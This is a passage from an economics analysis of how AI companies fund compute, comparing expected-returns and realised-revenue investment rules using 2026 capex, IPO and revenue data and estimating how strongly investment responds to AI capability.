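GATE's planner spends whatever the future benefits of AI justify, but companies also have to raise the money. A model that replaces the planner with companies needs a rule for how much they invest. Two simple candidates are to base investment on expected returns or on realised revenue.

Under the expected-returns rule, a company keeps investing until the last dollar only just pays for itself:

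$$1 = \sum_{s=1}^{\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[\pi_{t+s}]}{(1+r)^s}$$

Here π<sub>*t*+*s*</sub> is the cash that a dollar invested in year *t* will bring in *s* years later, and *r* is the return that investors require. Past revenue matters only as evidence about the future. Under the realised-revenue rule, a company can't invest more than the cash it has earned plus what lenders will advance against it:

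$$I_t \le (1+b)\,F_t$$

*F* is the year's operating cash flow (the cash the business generates before paying for new buildings and equipment), and *b* is the amount lenders advance for each dollar of that cash flow. A company can face both rules at once, one as an incentive and the other as a limit, in which case it spends the smaller of the two amounts.

### One capability path, two spending paths

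Suppose a dollar's worth of compute brings in 40 cents of cash a year, as long as customers have a use for it, and a quarter of all compute wears out each year. If investors require a 15% return, the 40 cents just cover 25 cents of wear and 15 cents of return. Suppose also that better AI doubles the amount of compute customers can use on these terms every year, from $100 billion in year 1 to $800 billion in year 4, and that progress then stops. Lenders advance 50 cents for each dollar of cash earned, and new compute takes a year to build.

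| Year | Compute customers can use | Spending under expected returns | Spending under realised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $125 billion | $60 billion |
| 2 | $200 billion | $250 billion | $81 billion |
| 3 | $400 billion | $500 billion | $109 billion |
| 4 | $800 billion | $200 billion | $148 billion |

The first company has $800 billion of compute in year 4, and the second reaches that amount in year 8. To build so far ahead of its revenue, the first company has to raise $595 billion from outsiders over three years. Its spending then drops by 60% in year 4, although nothing has gone wrong, because it only has to replace worn-out chips.

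The second company would probably grow faster than in the example, since it could charge more while compute is scarce. But the example takes progress in AI as given. If more compute also made AI better, the first company would pull further ahead.

The two companies also react differently to news. If both learn in year 2 that AI will improve faster than they thought, the first orders more chips immediately. The second has to wait until the improvement brings in money, unless lenders respond to the news by raising *b*.

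### How the large cloud companies pay for capex

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most spending on AI infrastructure. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), put together their capex from company filings:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
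|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex, $ billion | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

These numbers include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. They also use financial years for Microsoft and Oracle, so the 2025 figure leaves out Microsoft's spending after June. The Financial Times counted about $410 billion for 2025 without Oracle, and about $725 billion planned for 2026 after first-quarter earnings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by the end of October the same four companies expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion, up from at least $640 billion in their January plans. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

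In the first nine months of 2026, operating cash flow at five Big Tech companies rose 29% to $542.9 billion, while their capex doubled to $556.9 billion, according to a Reuters analysis reported in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026). Capex had not exceeded operating cash flow in any earlier year of the data, which begin in 2011.

By those figures, capex rose by about $280 billion and operating cash by about $122 billion. Cutting share buybacks by 83% freed another $68 billion. The companies had to get the remaining $90 billion or so from borrowing, new shares or savings. They borrowed much more than that, issuing $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Some of that money probably refinanced old debt or will pay for construction in 2027.

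The companies differ a lot. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, gives free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) for the third quarter of 2026:

| | Capex | Free cash flow | Growth in cloud revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $76 billion | −$33.5 billion | 39% |
| Alphabet | $51 billion | −$9.1 billion | 103% |
| Microsoft | $45 billion | $18.6 billion | 48% |
| Meta | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion | sells ads, not cloud services |

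Until 2025, these companies stayed well within the limit set by the realised-revenue rule. In the first nine months of that year, they spent about two thirds of their operating cash on capex and returned 27% to shareholders, so a shortage of cash can't have been limiting their capex. In 2026, capex grew more than three times as fast as cash. So far, expected returns therefore explain the growth in spending better than realised revenue does.

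The limit is much closer now, though. With buybacks nearly gone, most further increases have to come from growth in operating cash or from outside funding. Lenders seem willing to lend a good deal. Amazon's third-quarter capex was 79% higher than its operating cash flow, so its *b* was at least 0.79 for that quarter if it didn't draw on its savings. For the five companies together over nine months, the equivalent figure is only 0.03. Microsoft isn't short of money either. It cut its plan for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity.

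Shareholders are less comfortable. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% after its results, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to AI spending, because advertising revenue was also disappointing and profits had dropped by a quarter.

Forecasters expect companies to invest more than their operating cash flow over the next few years. 王 reports that the rating agency S&P expects six large companies, including SpaceX, to have negative cash flow after investment in 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029. Bank of America, cited in LaC News24, estimates capex of up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and a cash shortfall of about $163 billion. Companies that invested only their operating cash would therefore spend about $1 trillion that year, 14% less. That difference is small for a timeline model, but if capex kept growing at 60% a year and cash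 at 29%, capex would be about 3.4 times operating cash after another five years.

Most of this cash doesn't come from AI. Microsoft's AI business was earning revenue of $37 billion a year in early 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter, which is less than a quarter of the $170 billion the company now plans to invest in 2026. Advertising, online shopping and older cloud services cover much of the rest. A realised-revenue rule that counted only AI revenue would have predicted far less spending than took place. Profits from search advertising also depend very little on what AI can do, so in a timeline model they are largely an exogenous source of money.

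### How Anthropic and OpenAI pay for compute

AI developers without an older business need investors much more than those with one. Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Its revenue in the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Compute and infrastructure cost twice its revenue in the first half of 2025, but 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 (The Indian Express, 2026, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*).

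Anthropic is therefore already paying for the compute it uses out of what customers pay. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company had $3.93 billion in cash from operations in the first half of 2026 and only $482 million in capex. The $80.7 billion loss that newspapers reported for the same period was mostly an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can swap for shares. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. The realised-revenue rule would have allowed all of Anthropic's spending, at least in these six months.

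The contracts Anthropic has signed for future compute are much bigger. Tully counts $630 billion, of which Anthropic has to pay 70% whether or not it uses the capacity. A New York Times tally that includes conditional agreements reaches $807 billion over the coming decade, or about $81 billion a year if spread evenly. If compute stayed at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $147 billion a year in revenue to cover that, slightly more than twice its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

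Doubling revenue seems plausible for a company that grew by about 45% in that quarter, although it had grown by about 140% in the quarter before. However, the actual payments won't be even, and Anthropic would have to keep making them for years after any slowdown. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said early in 2026 that a company that planned for tenfold annual growth and got fivefold would go bankrupt.

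Suppliers carry part of this risk. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Anthropic has four main sources of money and compute besides its customers:

- **Shares.** Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, and they have promised up to $35 billion more between them on certain conditions.
- **Convertible notes.** Anthropic can draw up to another $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google.
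- **Chip leases.** Separate companies borrow money, buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. Two such deals raised $35 billion and $63 billion.
- **Long-term compute contracts.** Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036.

The leases help explain why Anthropic's own capex is so small. Measuring its investment from its cash flow statement would miss nearly all the hardware that others buy on its behalf.

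Anthropic raised a further $81.3 billion in its public offering in November 2026. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of the shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, and investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were for sale. The company's market value after its first day was about $2 trillion, roughly 30 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Investors would not pay that much for Anthropic's current revenue alone. In this case the money available to a developer depends almost entirely on expected returns, so the limit in the second rule changes with the beliefs behind the first.

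These arrangements also make it harder to measure realised revenue. When Google invests in Anthropic and Anthropic rents chips from Google, some of Google's investment comes back as cloud revenue. For Anthropic alone, the effect on current figures is modest. Its compute bill for the second quarter was $5.6 billion, about 5% of the $110 billion that the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google earned in the following quarter. The effect on future revenue could be much bigger, because the cloud companies are building data centres to fulfil contracts with customers who have not yet earned the money to pay for them.

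OpenAI is a private company and doesn't publish comparable accounts, so its losses are harder to pin down. Its early finance came largely from its main supplier, Microsoft. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) notes that Microsoft invested over $13 billion between 2019 and 2023 and received a claim on roughly 49% of the future profits of OpenAI's commercial arm. OpenAI has also committed to use about 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, starting in 2027. It has postponed its stock market listing until 2027, so for now private investors, lenders and suppliers must fund whatever its customers don't cover. Its reported plan to spend $856 billion on compute through 2030, from a base of about $13 billion a year in mid-2025, can't be a response to revenue it has already earned.

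### What the spending implies about beliefs

If companies invest based on expected returns, their spending is evidence of what they expect. Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter therefore work backwards from capex to the productivity gain that would justify it.

Their model splits the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each sector is

$$Y = z^{1-\alpha} K^{\alpha}$$

where *K* is the sector's capital, *z* is its productivity, and α is one third. Companies add capital until the extra output from one more dollar just covers the required return and wear. With this formula, the best amount of capital is proportional to *z*. If AI becomes twice as productive, companies should own twice as much AI capital, whatever return investors require, provided that return hasn't changed.

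To estimate the starting stock, Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion of capex in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. At their wear rate of 25% a year, the stock was $620 billion. Capex from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. This has to cover a year's wear on the old stock, the jump to the new stock, and three years' wear on the new stock. If *X* is the factor by which productivity has risen, then

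$$2452 = 620\left[0.25 + (X - 1) + 3 \times 0.25\,X\right]$$

which gives *X* = 2.7. Companies are investing as if AI had become 2.7 times as productive. The AI sector was only about 3% of the economy before the boom, so the effect on total output is much smaller, about 5% by 2030. Even that is far more than the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years.

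Wachter and Wachter then add the possibility of further booms, each as large as the first. They put the chance of another boom at 50% in both 2029 and 2030.

| Further booms | Probability | Extra output by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The investment data support only the 2.7 figure. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents maximum uncertainty, so the probabilities in the table are not estimates of what investors believe.

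They assume a 4% chance of a boom each year after 2030, which they derive from stock prices. American shares pay about 1% of their price in dividends each year. If investors require a real return of 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year, and a 4% annual chance of a 2.7-fold boom gives that growth on average. This derivation is the weakest step because it applies a growth rate for the whole stock market to the AI sector. It also leaves out buybacks, which were more than twice dividends at the five large companies in the first nine months of 2025.

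The estimate of 2.7 depends on some debatable choices too. Three quarters of the $2,452 billion was still a forecast when the paper came out in June 2026, and no company had given official guidance for 2027. Applying the same method to 2024 and 2025 alone gives a factor of 1.4, and stopping at 2026 gives 2.0. Using more recent figures, October's guidance for 2026 and the $1.3 trillion that 王 reports as the industry's expectation for 2027, would raise the estimate to about 2.9.

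The starting stock has an even larger effect. The $155 billion for 2022 includes Amazon's warehouses and a lot of ordinary computing. If only half of it was for AI, and the other half continued unchanged, the factor would be about 4.4.

Another assumption is that nobody invests before 2028 in anticipation of the next boom. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that this is unrealistic and that dropping it would lower the estimate. Under their formula for the best capital stock, if companies already saw a 50% chance each year of another boom of the same size, a 1.9-fold rise in productivity would be enough to justify the same stock. Capex therefore doesn't show whether companies believe AI is already very productive or expect it to be soon.

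The growth of spending doesn't fit a single jump in productivity very well either. Standard investment models predict that spending rises quickly after such a jump and then slows. Actual capex growth has instead sped up, from 51% in 2024 to 69% and then a forecast 98%. Delays in building chip factories and power supplies may explain some of this, and so may companies becoming more optimistic each year.

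The paper can't show which investment rule is right, because it assumes the expected-returns rule and leaves out any difficulty in raising money. If a shortage of cash had limited companies' investment, their true expectations would be higher than 2.7. Companies had plenty of cash in 2024 and 2025, so this correction is probably small for those years, but it may grow as they borrow more.

Companies may also simply be wrong, as Wachter and Wachter recognise. They mention the telecommunications companies that laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, argues that the distinction between a justified boom and a bubble is too rigid, because optimism can help to make itself come true. In his model, capital grows according to

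$$\frac{\dot K}{K} = \psi \ln q - \delta$$

where *q* is the market value of capital divided by the cost of replacing it, ψ is how strongly investment responds, and δ is wear. Optimism raises *q*, and companies build more. AI then takes over more tasks, and income shifts from workers to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of it. Their savings eventually bring interest rates down, which justifies the high prices that investors paid at the start.

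For some parameter values, an economy with the same technology can settle at either a low or a high level of capital, depending on investors' confidence. Spending then depends partly on confidence, which neither capability nor revenue determines, and a loss of confidence can reverse the boom. It is unclear whether the real economy has such parameter values. Caballero shows that sufficiently productive AI would leave only the high level, while faster obsolescence or more expensive finance could eliminate the high level.

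### Rivalry and other reasons to spend ahead of revenue

An investment can be profitable for one company but not for the industry as a whole, because some of the profit is taken from rivals. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 paper by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz on research races where the winner takes most of the market. Each company invests because it might win, and together they spend more than they would if they cooperated. The five cloud companies are building for overlapping customers, so their total capex may imply a larger gain than any consistent set of beliefs would support.

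Wachter and Wachter repeated their calculation for each company separately, as though it would be the only survivor. The required gain was a factor of 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They conclude that the implied gain is high even for individual companies. But a company may also build because it expects to take customers from its competitors, and the test doesn't distinguish this from expecting AI to become more productive. If each of the five expected its market share to grow by half, the gain needed to justify their total spending would fall from 2.7 to 1.8, but their plans couldn't all succeed.

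Rivalry can also make a company invest to protect its existing business. Google's managers admit that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as traditional search links, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report. Replacing the links looks like a poor investment compared with today's profits, but a much better one if the alternative is losing those searches to another company's chatbot.

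Suppose a company expects to lose $30 billion of profit a year for ten years if it doesn't build competitive AI. At a required return of 15%, avoiding that loss is worth about $150 billion today, even if the AI never brings in a new customer. Two such companies could spend $300 billion between them and end up with the same market they started with. Both would be following the expected-returns rule, but a model based only on new AI revenue would not explain their spending.

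If defence were the main motive, the companies with the most to lose should have expanded most. The figures for individual companies don't clearly show this. Oracle has by far the highest factor but had a small cloud business to defend, and much of its growth comes from contracts in which customers prepay for the chips or supply them. Alphabet, whose search business is under threat, is in the middle. The sample is only five companies, and Oracle's factor is high partly because its capex started at just $5 billion.

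Developers feel the same pressure. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over its own research and development. That is a reason to pay for compute that no customer has asked for. Rivalry adds to the incentive to spend, but a company still has to find the money. SpaceX, which runs the Colossus data centres, raised about $86 billion from its June listing, slightly less than the $88.1 billion it plans to invest in 2026. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX plans to invest $278 billion in 2027. SpaceX has also begun to lease chips, in a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

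Ordinary demand explains a good part of the spending. Cloud revenue is growing by 39% to 103% a year, and Microsoft would have invested more in the third quarter if its suppliers had delivered on time. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy estimate that new data centres could soon add about as much to output each year as companies are spending to build them. Their calculation assumes current prices and usage, but prices could fall once the new capacity opens, and some of the customers are developers who pay with investors' money.

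State support seems to matter much less, although the evidence is thin. Carpinelli and colleagues mention that incentives under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 US law, helped some American chip factories begin production. Such subsidies increase the supply of chips in the long run, but they don't pay for data centres. The large cloud companies' operating cash, borrowing and share sales can account for their capex in 2026.

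## How strongly investment responds to revenue and capability

A model in which better AI attracts more investment has to specify how much more. When effective compute rises by 1%, AI revenue rises by *b*%, and when revenue rises by 1%, investment rises by *a*%. Multiplying these two elasticities gives *x* = *ab*, the percentage by which investment rises for each 1% rise in effective compute.

### The loop formula

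If investment grows *x* times as fast as effective compute, then *g<sub>M</sub>* = *x* *g<sub>E</sub>*. Putting this into the growth identity gives

$$g_M = \frac{x}{1-x}\,(g_H + g_S)$$

Suppose *x* is 0.5, and better chips and algorithms raise effective compute by 1%. Investment then rises by 0.5%, which buys another 0.5% of effective compute, which brings in another 0.25% of investment, and so on. The increases in investment add up to 1%.

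The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses an assumed continuous rate of 1.4 a year for the combined improvement in hardware and algorithms, which corresponds to chips improving 1.35-fold and algorithms threefold each year.

| *x* | Yearly growth in spending | The same, if chip supply is tight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.8-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 4.1-fold | 2.3-fold |
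| 0.8 | 270-fold | 4.4-fold |

Small errors in *x* matter much more when *x* is large. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 raises spending growth from 1.4-fold to 1.8-fold a year, while going from 0.5 to 0.8 gives an impossibly high growth rate. As *x* approaches 1, the growth rate in the formula goes to infinity. At 1 or above, no steady growth rate exists, because every increase in effective compute leads to enough new spending to produce another increase at least as large.

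Lags delay the long-run growth rate without changing it. Suppose investment takes 18 months to respond, and faster algorithmic progress adds 0.2 to the growth rate of effective compute. If *x* is 0.5, feedback eventually doubles this increase to 0.4, and 88% of the full increase has arrived after three years. If *x* is 0.9, feedback eventually multiplies the increase by ten, but only about a quarter of the full increase has arrived after three years. Growth could therefore look ordinary for several years even if the feedback is strong.

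Supply limits change the long-run rate. In *GATE*'s cost formula, spending a hundred times as much in a year buys only about four times as many chips, so 1% more money buys about 0.3% more compute. With that ratio, used in the last column of the table, growth stays finite until *x* reaches about 3.3. The ratio is for a sudden one-year surge in spending, so it is probably too low over a decade, when companies have time to build more chip factories.

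### How revenue rises with capability

To link capability to revenue in its August 2026 forecasts, the AI Futures Project measured capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. It reports that the leading AI developer's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes a value from Epoch AI's work on how the same index responds to compute. Multiplying training compute by *e* (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points, so a tenfold increase adds about 15. If better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute, ten times the effective compute brings 15 more points and ten times the revenue, which makes *b* almost exactly 1.

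The match is partly a coincidence of which company is in front. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so each revenue series implies its own value of *b*:

| Revenue series | Yearly growth | ECI points per tenfold revenue | Implied *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, end of 2024 to end of 2025 | 9-fold | 15 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI, 2024 to 2025 | 3.3-fold | 27 | 0.56 |
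| Frontier AI companies, late 2025 | 4.1-fold | 23 | 0.66 |
| Typical AI developer | about 3-fold | 29 | 0.51 |

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion at the end of that year, $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026, according to the investment firm InterCapital. OpenAI's rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. The figure for frontier companies is the AI Futures Project's interpretation of Epoch AI's data, and the typical rate comes from Cunningham and colleagues.

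The industry's *b* is probably closer to 0.6 than to 1. Anthropic grew faster than its rivals, so some of its growth must have come from customers who would otherwise have paid OpenAI or Google, and those sales don't give the industry more money for compute. Anthropic's growth then slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz blames this partly on competition, because customers disliked several Claude releases and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. A company's revenue depends on its lead over rivals as well as on its capability, and leads cancel out across the industry.

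The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the fit to hold either. It assumes that revenue will grow five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's has grown tenfold a year for several years. Since the project also assumes that the index will rise by 15 points a year, this implies a *b* of 0.70 to 0.85. It warns that the fit ignores the compute companies use to serve customers and the profit they make on it, and that the relationship may not be exponential.

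Profit margins have changed a great deal. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2025, and 85 cents a year later. Revenue rose 14-fold while serving costs rose 2.3-fold. According to the filing, Anthropic also had more demand than it had compute to serve, so revenue in this period may have reflected scarce compute as well as capability.

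*b* could also fall because the index may rise without customers gaining much. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which help the rest of the economy. If progress concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, such as optimising code, scores could keep rising while revenue per point declines.

### The research loop lowers the threshold

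AI can speed up its own progress both by attracting investment and by helping researchers improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of each of these loops by multiplying the elasticities along it, just as *x* is the product of *a* and *b*. They show that the strengths add up, and that progress accelerates without any outside push once the total exceeds 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the research loop would reach a strength of 1 on its own if each extra point on the index made AI research 15% more productive. Staff at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from using Claude in early 2026, when the company's models were up to 16 points ahead of those of February 2025. That comes to 9% a point if the whole gain is real, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very unlikely. At that rate, the research loop would have a strength of about 0.6, and the total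 would exceed 1 if *x* were above 0.4.

A third term in their condition covers the extra compute that investment provides for experiments and AI researchers, which lowers the required *x* a little more. So an *x* well below 1, the threshold in the simple formula, may cause acceleration if AI already helps researchers substantially. But a research loop of 0.6 is close to an upper limit, and with a loop of 0.2 the threshold for *x* would be almost 0.8.

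To keep the condition simple, Cunningham and colleagues assume that compute accumulates one-for-one with output, which sets *a* to 1. They leave estimating the economic loop to later work and expect it to run more slowly than the research loop.

Setting *a* at 1 makes sense as a long-run benchmark, because AI capital and the output it produces eventually rise in the same proportion in Wachter and Wachter's model. In the short run, spending rises by a larger proportion than revenue because companies have to build the extra capital. For example, a company with $100 billion of compute, a quarter of which wears out each year, normally spends $25 billion a year on replacement. If its revenue rises by 10% and it wants 10% more compute within the year, it has to spend $35 billion, a rise of 40%. Spending then settles at $27.5 billion a year. The elasticity is therefore 4 in the first year and 1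 in the long run, and a timeline model that used the first-year value would greatly overestimate how strongly spending responds to revenue over the next decade.

### A naive estimate

The obvious way to measure *a* is to divide the growth of investment by the growth of revenue. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion to over $20 billion. The capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta went from $410 billion in 2025 to a planned $725 billion in 2026. Taking logarithms,

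$$a \approx \frac{\ln(725/410)}{\ln(20/6)} = \frac{0.57}{1.20} \approx 0.47$$

With a *b* of 0.6, this would make *x* about 0.3. The estimate looks plausible, but other choices of data that are just as reasonable give very different answers:

| Revenue or cash | Investment | Naive *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's annualised revenue, 2024 to 2025 | Capex of the four companies, 2025 to 2026 | 0.26 |
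| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2024 to 2025 | Capex of the four companies, 2025 to 2026 | 0.47 |
| Anthropic's revenue, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | Anthropic's spending on compute, same period | 0.51 |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2025 to May 2026 | Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, end of 2025 to June 2026 | 0.95 |
| Operating cash flow of five Big Tech companies, first nine months of 2025 to 2026 | Capex of the same companies | 2.7 |

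Two of these rows combine one company's revenue with other companies' investment. OpenAI doesn't own most of its data centres, and the four cloud and advertising companies pay for theirs mainly from businesses that have little to do with OpenAI. Ideally the calculation would use the investing companies' own AI revenue, but Carpinelli and colleagues note that the cloud companies don't report it separately from revenue from ordinary cloud services, which probably still bring in most of the money.

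The investment figures also have gaps. When a cloud company rents capacity from a specialist data centre owner such as CoreWeave, the rent counts as an operating expense. Wachter and Wachter estimate that four such owners and xAI spent about $17 billion on capex in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025, none of which appears in the big companies' totals.

Anthropic's own accounts avoid most of these problems. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion a year later, while its compute spending rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. The ratio of log growth in compute spending to log growth in revenue is 0.51, close to the naive estimate from OpenAI and the cloud companies. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* cautions that Anthropic's gross accounting makes its revenue look larger than that of developers who report net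 figures. This affects the level of revenue more than its growth, because resellers' fees are part of sales and marketing spending, which was about a fifth of revenue in early 2026.

### Why the ratio doesn't measure a response

Anthropic's figures don't show how its investment responds to revenue, because it buys compute 12 to 18 months before using it. Anthropic states in its filing that its compute "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". The $8.95 billion it spent in early 2026 mostly reflects decisions it made in late 2024 and early 2025, when its annualised revenue was around $1 billion. When demand exceeds the capacity it has booked, Anthropic can buy short-term compute, but usually at a higher price.

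Purchase commitments track investment decisions more closely than spending does. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's minimum commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June 2026. Revenue grew about as fast over roughly the same months, which gives the 0.95 in the table. But commitments cover many years, so a company can appear to invest more by signing a longer contract, without using any more compute per year. Six months of data from one very unusual company is also limited evidence.

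Even perfect timing data wouldn't show whether revenue drives compute spending or the reverse. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and the company links this to capacity it had bought earlier, which trained the models that customers now pay for. Investors might simply decide to fund four times as much compute every year, with better models bringing in revenue as a by-product. Alternatively, developers might put a fixed share of their revenue growth into compute. Both cases can produce the same two series, and therefore the same ratio, but if customers stopped paying, spending would fall only in the second case. Any two quantities that grow exponentially have a steady ratio of growth rates, whether or not one affects the other.

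News about AI also moves revenue and investment together. A model that is better than expected brings in customers and convinces investors that the next one will be worth more. Dividing the change in investment by the change in revenue therefore treats investors' optimism as a response to sales. Cunningham and colleagues note that current revenue covers only a minor part of most developers' spending, with investors funding the rest. They suggest defining the response as the additional budget, from any source, that a given improvement in capability generates. This would measure *x* directly, without using revenue, but it would still need data on improvements that investors hadn't already expected.

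Suppliers that finance their own customers bias the ratio further. Amazon and Google, for example, both invest in Anthropic and sell it compute, as Hindustan Times describes. Suppose a cloud company with $100 billion of revenue invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the company's cloud. The cloud company's revenue rises by 10%. If it also raises capex by 10% to serve the developer, the naive elasticity is 1, even though its own belief in AI caused both increases and other customers haven't spent any more.

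Circular spending affects growth rates more than totals. Anthropic's compute bill is small next to the cloud revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but in the second quarter of 2026 it was about $4.2 billion higher than a year earlier, roughly a tenth of the growth in their cloud revenue. Not all of this is circular, since Anthropic buys some of its compute from other suppliers and its revenue from customers now exceeds its compute costs. OpenAI relies more on investors, so its spending would presumably add to the effect.

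### What past growth allows

Actual spending growth gives a rough upper limit on *x*. If the feedback alone had raised spending, *x* would equal *g<sub>M</sub>*/*g<sub>E</sub>*. If other factors, such as competition or general enthusiasm for deep learning, also raised it, *x* is lower than this ratio.

The cost of the largest training runs has grown at a continuous rate of about 0.88 a year. With hardware and algorithms improving at 1.4 a year, the limit is 0.88/(0.88 + 1.4), or 0.38. The planned rise in the four companies' capex gives 0.29. An *x* of 0.5 would have quadrupled spending every year, so it fits the record only if chip shortages have held spending back.

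The growth of training costs didn't speed up when AI products began to earn a lot of money, although the growth of capex did. This suggests that the part of *x* that works through revenue has been smaller than 0.38 so far.

This is probably because developers spent the new money on things other than their largest run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. They also quote OpenAI's statement that the part of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year, from at least $1.2 billion to at least $5.9 billion. Money spent this way speeds up algorithmic progress, so its effect on effective compute appears in *g<sub>S</sub>* instead of *g<sub>M</sub>*. A model that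 applies *x* only to the training budget would leave out this effect.

A central value of about 0.3 for *x* fits most of this evidence, and anything above 0.4 requires binding limits on supply. The evidence doesn't rule out lower values, because past growth would look the same if *x* were zero and investors had been determined to spend more each year.

### Data that would identify the effect

To measure how investment responds to revenue, researchers need an event that changes revenue without changing what investors expect from AI. Economists have found such events in other industries. Owen Lamont showed that when the oil price collapsed in 1986, oil companies also cut investment in their non-oil businesses, whose prospects hadn't changed in the same way. Joshua Rauh found that American companies cut capital spending when the law required them to pay more into their pension funds. Studies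 usually find a weaker link between market value and investment, partly because share prices are a noisy measure of what new capital is worth. The oil and pension results show that cash itself can affect investment, but they come mostly from mature companies, and the size of the effect may not carry over to AI.

A similar test is possible for Alphabet and Meta, which pay for data centres largely from advertising. If a retail downturn reduced advertising but left demand for AI unchanged, their chip orders could be compared with those of Microsoft, which depends much less on advertising. For example, if Meta's operating cash fell by 10% and its orders by 3%, both relative to Microsoft's, the elasticity of investment to cash would be 0.3. Search advertising is less suitable for this test because AI answers may be reducing it, so a fall in search revenue could also reflect developments in AI.

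Unexpected results from new models would help measure how investment responds to capability. Cunningham and colleagues ask for credible estimates of how developers' cost of raising money changes with capability. Anthropic's move to the stock market should make this easier, since researchers could use its daily share price to measure how investors respond to each release. A researcher could collect forecasts of a model's score before its release, compare them with the actual score, and see how much the share price moves and how much compute the company orders in the following quarters. The calculation would have to include rivals, because a strong model from Anthropic can make it harder for OpenAI to raise money.

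Both tests require data on when companies ordered compute, but published accounts mostly show when it arrived. Microsoft comes closest to disclosing this. It reports leases that it has signed but not yet started to use, which rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* notes that Anthropic's filing gives amounts for many individual contracts but redacts the total. Long-term contracts probably also make the response lopsided, because a company can sign for more capacity as soon as revenue rises but has to keep paying for years if revenue falls. A single value of *x* would then overstate how quickly spending drops, and researchers would have to estimate the response to good and bad news separately.

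## How economic growth raises the ceiling on training budgets

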